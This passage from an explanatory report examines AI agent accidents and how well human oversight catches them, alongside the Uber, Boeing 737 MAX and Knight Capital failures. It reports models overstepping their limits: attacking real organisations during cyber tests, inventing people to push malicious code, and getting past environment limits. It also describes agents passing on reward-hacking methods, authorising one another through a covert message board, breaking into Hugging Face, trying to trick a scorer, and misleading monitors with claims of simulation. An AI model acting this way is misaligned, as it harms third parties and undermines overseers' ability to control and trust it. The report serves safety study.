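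The rates do not show steady progress from older to newer models either. Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 21%. Both rates were lower than those of the two newer models, although versions of both Opus models had attacked real organisations. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and its successors are clearly better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disagree over whether the improvement comes from training or from the models noticing that they are in a test.

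### The false briefing and the failure to stop

There is a good case that the false briefing caused the harm. The models had been told to attack something and assured that nothing real was within reach. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website was not clear proof of a mistake. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 also each had a task they could no longer complete and no working way to abandon it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. In July it judged the first three to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but it revised that view in September.

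But the briefing explains some of the incidents much better than others. It cannot explain why Opus 4.7 continued, because that model had identified the company as real. The missing list of permitted systems is a better excuse in that case, but still a weak one, because the model dropped its claim to have permission as soon as someone asked where the permission came from.

Even if Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that belief would not justify its actions. When asked for the probability that its target was real, the model once answered 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% after the researchers asked why it was going ahead. Even a 5% chance should have been enough to stop it, because it stood to gain only a flag in an exercise, while any harm would fall on strangers who had never agreed to take part. A demolition crew can reasonably start work if a foreman says the building is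 empty, but if the crew then hears voices inside, it should stop, even if the voices are probably a recording.

Mythos 5 could easily have stopped and reported what it had found instead of guessing. One objection is that a model that stops at every small doubt would be useless for this kind of testing, because a realistic exercise always leaves some doubt. That is a reason to tell the model exactly which systems it may attack, but it doesn't justify guessing.

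A case at UK AISI helps distinguish the two explanations, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst incident, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

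The comparison was imperfect because the institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to think that the task had no permitted solution. Yet Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up experiments in which the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. This behaviour can clearly occur without a false statement about internet access.

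The most reasonable conclusion is that the misconfiguration made the four Anthropic incidents possible, and the models' misjudgments then led to harm. The relative importance of these two causes varied. The briefing and the broken exit explain much of what the early Opus 4.6 did, while Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had ample reason to stop. The testers still share responsibility. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

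Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for the break-ins, but less so for the habits behind them. In other simulated tests, Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 70%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Users will sometimes describe the situation wrongly or set an impossible task without noticing, and an agent that is safe only when its instructions are accurate will then cause accidents.

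## Why human supervisors miss errors

Companies often rely on a person to catch an agent's misjudgments before they do harm. The water company's supervisor stopped checking after forty harmless batches. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why lapses like this are normal. It discusses industrial plants under automatic control, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers often automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the leftovers and gets two new tasks: monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge's point is that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. People in this position miss errors in four main ways:

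- Over-reliance, also called automation bias: they accept what the system does because it is usually right.
- Vigilance loss: their attention fades because almost nothing happens.
- Mode confusion: they misunderstand what the automation is doing, or which of its settings is active.
- Skill loss: they lack the practice they need to judge a problem or take over.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A classic remedy is to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

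Operators also lose skill when they stop using it. An experienced operator can adjust a plant smoothly with a few movements, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring the plant, the experienced operator may control it no better than a beginner, but has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant is hardest to control. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. The same could happen in software, where many of the people who now review AI agents' code learned by writing their own.

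Bainbridge also described a problem that closer attention does not solve. When a company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster and use more information than a person can, the person assigned to check those decisions can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An engineer who gives an AI agent a day's worth of programming to save time has the same difficulty, because checking the code properly could take much of the time saved.

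### The test car in Tempe

The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 had little to do for most of the trip. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
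|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian, who is pushing a bicycle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The system works out that a collision is imminent, but holds back hard braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

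Uber's automated driving system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each change erased the record of where the pedestrian had been, so the system never predicted the pedestrian's path. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before braking, to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

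The operator streamed a television show on a phone for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of the time looking down. The operator had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had received a reward for good performance a few months before. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. They called the long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", their term for poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails, and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This suggests that making a system more reliable can make people worse at supervising it.

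Over-reliance explains this crash better than a natural limit on attention does. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, well under the half-hour or so that Bainbridge says people can stay attentive when little is happening. The operator had also chosen to play a TV show, against company rules. After 73 trips on the same route, that choice may well have felt safe.

Uber had also made itself more dependent on this one operator. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from its test cars. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and the car's standard emergency braking avoided the collision in 17. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time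 in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the cameras only began to address the problem.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes was automation rather than AI, because it followed a fixed rule and did not learn. The crashes are still relevant because they show the risk of a manufacturer relying on people to correct automation that those people don't understand.

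Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the new model's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed too steep an angle. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

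On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly towards the end, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that Boeing allowed them three seconds, although the Lion Air crew did not know that the system existed. Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's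 control column, and it made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The pilots had to find one cause behind several alarms, some of which pointed to other problems.

A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same fault. They solved the problem by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail, but only after almost four minutes and 12 MCAS activations. The Ethiopian crew had more help, because Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin about the symptoms after the first crash. They also used the cut-off switches, but with the nose still pushed down they could not regain control. The flight data suggest that they later restored the power and that MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

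Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, Ethiopia's final report listed MCAS as the only probable cause, while the American and French agencies objected that the crew had not corrected the tail enough or reduced thrust. The objection is fair, since a crew that used the controls differently might have survived, but it does little to support Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. On all three flights, the pilots responded differently from what Boeing expected. Boeing had relied partly on that assumption when it rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined which safety requirements the design had to meet.

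A company relies on reviewers much as Boeing relied on pilots when it gives an agent wide access because someone will approve each action. The reviewer then becomes part of the safety case, and the company needs evidence of how often reviewers catch errors. Reviewers often have more time than the pilots, who had seconds or minutes, because many agents can wait at a prompt for as long as the reviewer likes. But Boeing could have explained MCAS in a page of the manual, whereas nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do to finish a task.

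Mode confusion is also possible with agents. The Cursor user whose agent ran commands after being told not to had relied on a broken mode. A permission can also be much broader than it looks. Claude Code lets users write rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of users had a rule allowing every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Anthropic doesn't say how many of that 43% realised how much their rules allowed. Someone who thinks of Python as one tool could easily miss that a Python program can delete files.

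### How often people approve what agents ask to do

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

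A high approval rate does not by itself prove that reviewers miss errors, because if nearly all requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The useful measure is how many dangerous requests people stop, and Anthropic paid for an experiment to measure this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

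The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a program reviews each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, although Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous request at random. Fatigue can't explain why testers who had seen few requests still missed about five in six of the dangerous ones. Some probably never read the command, and others may have read it without understanding it or assumed that the agent had a good reason. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which would call for different remedies.

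Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Even so, the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety checks had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

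Users supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports from an Anthropic study of February 2026 that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Growing trust could explain the increase in automatic approval, but The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. More interruptions don't necessarily mean better safety either, because users may interrupt over style or direction, and someone watching five sessions at once can easily miss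 a deletion.

### One dangerous request every five days

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 requests a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 0.2 dangerous requests a day, or one about every five days. In a working year of 250 days, the reviewer sees 50,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous. With the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, the year would go roughly like this:

| Reviewer | Share caught | Caught in a year | Missed in a year |
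|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 8 or 9 | 41 or 42 |
| Testers, whole study | 13.6% | 7 | 43 |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 44 or 45 | 5 or 6 |

If all 200 requests came in one session, 150 would come after the fiftieth, so the lowest human detection rate would apply for most of the day. The real rate could be even lower, because people are worse at detecting rare failures, and this reviewer sees a dangerous command only once a week, while each tester saw one within a single session.

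The reviewer also learns very little from experience. If the dangerous requests arrive at random, about four days in five contain none. Someone who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time and finishes early. Spending a minute on each request would take three hours and twenty minutes a day, or almost 17 hours for each dangerous request. Few employers would pay for that, and few reviewers would keep it up after a quiet month.

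The rate of one dangerous request in 1,000 is an assumption, and a careful company might have far fewer. But reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when dangerous requests are rarer, so the number they miss may not fall as fast as the number of dangerous requests.

### Explanations, warnings and independent information

Defenders of human oversight can reply that approving hundreds of small commands is a bad use of people. On this view, people review well when they have few decisions to make, each decision matters, and they have information that did not come from the agent.

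Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste, not danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Some users already review selectively. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent write code on its own but personally checks its comments on colleagues' work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

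Supervisors can miss errors even when they have few decisions to make. Early in their sessions, the testers had made few decisions but still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. A second reviewer, which Amazon lacked, would add little if both reviewers approved requests out of habit.

When a supervisor asks an agent to explain each request, the explanation can contain the same mistake as the action. If the PocketOS agent had explained itself in advance, it might well have said that the deletion would affect only the test system, which would have reassured the reviewer. Anthropic's experiment didn't compare requests with and without explanations, so it doesn't show how much explanations help. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

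Warnings help if they arrive in time and identify the right problem. Volvo's disabled system would have warned the Tempe operator 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have been enough. The 737 MAX pilots received many warnings, but none indicated that MCAS was responding to a bad sensor. The NTSB therefore recommended systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alarms sound together. A reviewer who sees warnings on one in ten harmless commands will probably learn to ignore them.

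The best-supported safeguard is to give supervisors information that does not come from the system they oversee, though the evidence comes mainly from individual accidents. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code knew the project and did not depend on the agent for information about it. But supervisors must also be able to recognise that the information is correct. On the Ethiopian flight, the first officer's instruments showed the true speed and altitude throughout, yet the crew could not make sense of the conflict with the captain's instruments in time.

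In Anthropic's data, humans added little by repeating a check that a program had already done. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who knows something the program does not could add much more. At the water company, someone who knew that the silent station ran only in heavy rain would have spotted the mistake with one look at the list of deletions.

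## How one error spreads and why it is noticed late

The water company's supervisor missed one deletion, and one pumping station failed in the rain. The same mistake could have done far more damage in four ways. If several stations had read their settings from the deleted record, all of them would have failed in the same storm. If other water companies were using the same model, it could have misread their silent stations too. Other agents at the company might have seen in a shared log that deleting silent stations counted as a finished job, and copied the method. And a faster agent could have worked through the whole database before the supervisor came back from the meeting.

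### A simple cascade model

Engineers who study blackouts often describe the spread of failures as a branching process. One failure causes some number of further failures, each of those causes more, and the cascade ends when a round produces none. The key number is R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure counts as 1. It causes R more on average, those cause R × R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

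1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 2 failures when R = 0.5 (1/0.5) and 10 when R = 0.9 (1/0.1). A small reduction in R therefore matters most when R is close to 1. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total to 5, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 only reduces the total from 2 to about 1.7.

When each failure causes an average of R = 1 further failures, the expected total number of failures has no finite value. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) calls this the critical point, above which a cascade either stays small or takes down much of the network. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) estimates that R is below 1 for blackouts, so the outages always die out eventually.

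A few huge cascades pull the model's average up to 10 failures, but most cascades are much smaller. If R is 0.9 and the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent random events), about 41% of first failures cause nothing else, and more than half of all cascades stop at one or two failures. Real blackouts are similarly uneven in size, according to *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016), which cites North American records. A company that has had nine small incidents could easily conclude that its errors don't spread.

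R also changes with conditions. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) gives the example of a power network running at full capacity, where the loss of one line can set off a cascade. This is another form of Perrow's tight coupling, since a failure in one part of a system with no slack spreads to other parts.

The formula also leaves out time. If each round of a cascade with R = 0.9 takes a day, someone may be able to step in after the first knock-on failures, when the expected total is only 1.9. If each round takes a second, the cascade will probably have run its full course, with an expected total of 10 failures, before anyone reads the first alert. The formula also applies only when one failure causes the next, not when many copies of a system make the same mistake separately. Without a measured value of R for AI agents, it can't predict the size of an AI accident, but it does show why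 a modest reduction in R can greatly reduce the expected number of failures.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software installation mistake cost the American brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and involved no AI. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

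The conditions for the accident had built up over nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using trading code called Power Peg, but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote new code that reused Power Peg's switch. A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

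When the market opened, the eighth server started running Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it did not detect that Knight had already filled its customers' orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes and ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for every minute that the fault lasted. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

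Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

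Knight noticed fairly quickly that something was wrong, but did not know what it was and had no procedure for when to disconnect. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At first, the damage came from one server repeating one error very fast. Then, in one attempt at a repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started up on those as well.

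The SEC (2013) also criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier events. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data when the market opened. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The settlement penalty was $12 million, which was small compared with the firm's 2012 loss.

### Many copies of one model

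Suppose 100 water companies each use an agent with a 1% chance per year of wrongly deleting a storm station's settings. If their errors are independent, about one company a year will have an accident, and its neighbours can lend it pumps and engineers. Now suppose all 100 agents run on the same model, which misreads a pattern of data that appears at every company at once, about once a century. There may be no accidents for 99 years, and then every company loses a station in the same week. The average number of accidents is the same in both cases, but in the second no company can spare pumps or engineers for the others.

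Real copies fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, with no contact between them, which shows that copies can repeat a specific and rather odd mistake. Anthropic says that each of its four incidents involved a single instance working alone. But re-runs of Anthropic's research model showed that copies don't always act alike, and different instructions and data will make their behavior differ more. A company that assumes its agents' errors are independent should still test that, particularly if it bought them all from the same supplier.

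### Agents that copy one another

Copies of an AI system that can read each other's work can also pick up errors from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six advanced models. Most of the agents (16,129) ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

The experiments concerned reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test required.

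When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, where the system marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then varied the details to find out what was driving this:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no cheat in view | 30 of 68 agents cheated, against 4 of 68 without the sentence |
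| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | Copying fell from 96% to 68% |
| An AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats | 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated |
| A warning from an honest agent, with the cheat unlabelled | 20% cheated |
| The same warning, with the cheat marked as accepted | 82% cheated |

The AI reviewer did its job almost perfectly, yet about a third of the agents cheated because they could still read the rejected work. This is perhaps the most useful result for anyone running such a system.

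Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents kept silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

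That last comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with labels, because for most agents, the spread itself determined whether they had a cheating neighbour. In another experiment, agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail, even with no cheat to copy. On a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

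It is less clear how much of this applies to accidents. Vaid's agents broke a rule they had been given, whereas the water company's agent misread its data. But Vaid's two explanations, that an accepted cheat works as permission and that it supplies a method, could apply to both cases. If an agent cleared a failed login by deleting a storage volume, and the job was marked "resolved" in the operations log, the next agent with a failed login would find both a method and apparent approval in the log.

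The effect probably runs in the same direction in accidents, but the 94% figure is probably too high for them. No agent in these experiments could pass without cheating, while most real jobs have a legitimate solution. The cheating also did no damage, and an agent might be more careful about deleting something. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

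Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are weak evidence of how often one would appear in practice. Something close to a real-world case had already happened before the study came out.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended this. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They ran with reduced safeguards and were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

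They did have one thing in common, a service inside OpenAI that supplied software packages. Many research jobs reached it with the same login. Agents began leaving notes for each other there, and the service turned into an unofficial message board that linked jobs which were meant to be independent. OpenAI's technical report and the company's summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give the sequence:

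| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note, asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. Staff discover that someone has gained administrator control of it, and take it offline |
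| 7 July | With the service rebuilt, the tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI starts an investigation |
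| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own tests and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used an account at another service that OpenAI does not name. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

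Hugging Face found the intrusion first, using its own AI-assisted monitoring. The company recognised that AI agents were responsible, but did not know whose they were or which model they ran on.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. It says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. They therefore treated the outage as a security problem with one service. The repair erased the message board only as a side effect, and the agents had a new one within three days. OpenAI believes that training had reinforced such improvised communication, which would help explain why deleting the notes achieved so little. The company now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

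The decision on 27 June is easier to understand because suspicious activity is normal in a test that asks agents to attack software, and an alert about it may look like a sign that the test is working. This also makes such a test risky to run on shared infrastructure, because staff can't easily tell an attack on the intended target from an attack on anything else.

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) quotes METR's finding that one agent worked out a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and that hundreds were using it within hours, which means that R in the cascade model was far above 1 during that time.

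Along with the method, the agents spread a false belief about the test's automatic scorer. Some had read that it also checked how they had found an answer, and they passed this on through the message board. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions online. The investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting them. OpenAI's summary gives largely the same account, but adds that the effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found. This is closer to an ordinary accident than anything in Vaid's experiments, because many agents acted on the same false information.

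The agents also gave each other permission. One hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's systems because the task did not seem to allow it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These exchanges fit Vaid's finding that approval spreads bad behaviour, though this was not a controlled experiment.

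According to METR (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week starting 7 July. Most of what is known about events inside the company in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI's own account.

### How long detection took

| Incident | First harm | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012 | Staff saw the positions build up | Noticed around the opening, stopped after 45 minutes |
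| Hugging Face, as the victim | 11 July 2026 | Its own monitoring | About two days |
| OpenAI, as the source | 11 July 2026 | An alert about other activity, then an investigation | Nine days |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | A search of old transcripts in August | About seven months |

Nine days is the count most favorable to OpenAI. The company took almost eight weeks from the first sighting of the message board in late May to understand what its agents had done.

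Anthropic's delay was much longer, even though the runs in its four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours. Its first search covered only the transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and it had left some out by mistake. Anthropic found the missing transcripts, including those from the January incident, only while gathering material for METR. A company can search its records carefully and still miss an accident if it is wrong about which systems were connected.

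The most likely reason for these differences is where the harm showed up. Knight could see the losses in its own accounts, and Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its own servers. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the damage to outsiders appeared only in test records full of simulated attacks. A developer can't count on a victim to raise the alarm, because a smaller organisation may not monitor its systems as well as Hugging Face does.

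Better monitoring should shorten the delay. OpenAI says that its current system for checking models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but such monitors can be misled. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated.

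An alert also has to lead to a decision. On 27 June OpenAI's staff received one, looked into it and let the run continue. Under a rule OpenAI has since introduced, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would be quick enough for an intrusion that unfolds over days, but at Knight Capital two-thirds of the 45 minutes would already have passed, and the agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds.

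## Accidents in power, transport and other public services

PocketOS eventually recovered the data that its agent had deleted. When an AI system runs a pump or a car, no backup can undo the damage, so it matters how much authority the system has over the equipment. There are three levels:

- **Advising:** the system gives a person a forecast, warning or recommendation, and the person decides what to do.
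- **Setting targets:** the system chooses a value, such as a water level, and an ordinary controller (a small industrial computer that follows fixed rules) works the equipment to reach it.
- **Commanding:** the system itself switches the pumps, opens the valves or steers.

Suppose a town's water tank contains 400 cubic metres at 6 pm, and the town uses 100 cubic metres an hour. An AI system wrongly forecasts low water use that evening and schedules the refill for midnight, when electricity is cheaper.

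| Authority | What the wrong forecast does | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | The operator reads a recommendation to wait | The operator may know about tonight's festival, and has four hours to notice the level falling |
| Setting targets | The controller receives a target that is too low | A fixed rule starts the pumps at 250 cubic metres, so they come on at 7.30 pm and nobody in town notices |
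| Commanding | The system keeps the pumps off | Perhaps nothing, in which case the taps run dry at 10 pm |

Giving an AI system more authority usually increases the risk, but advice works much like a command if the operator accepts every recommendation unread. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands. The fixed rule protects the town only if its limit is right and the AI system cannot change it.

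### Where public services stand in 2026

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that control physical processes. The guidance sorts uses of AI by their place in a plant's network, from sensors at the bottom to business offices at the top. In most of its examples, AI gives advice, such as predicting when a generator will need maintenance. Closer to the equipment, some modern controllers run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads. Language models are typically used in the business offices, where they may process data exported from the plant.

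The guidance recommends that operators continue to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They should also send data out to the AI system instead of giving it standing access to the plant's network, and decide in advance when to return to non-AI control. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

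This advice is sensible, but it is voluntary, and CISA does not say how much active control is too much. Relying on human involvement also offers less protection than it seems to, because CISA itself warns that false alarms distract operators and that people who depend on AI lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a utility may be using it without having chosen to. CISA therefore tells operators to require suppliers to disclose it.

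CISA's list mixes established uses with potential ones and doesn't give numbers, so it can only support a rough picture of each service.

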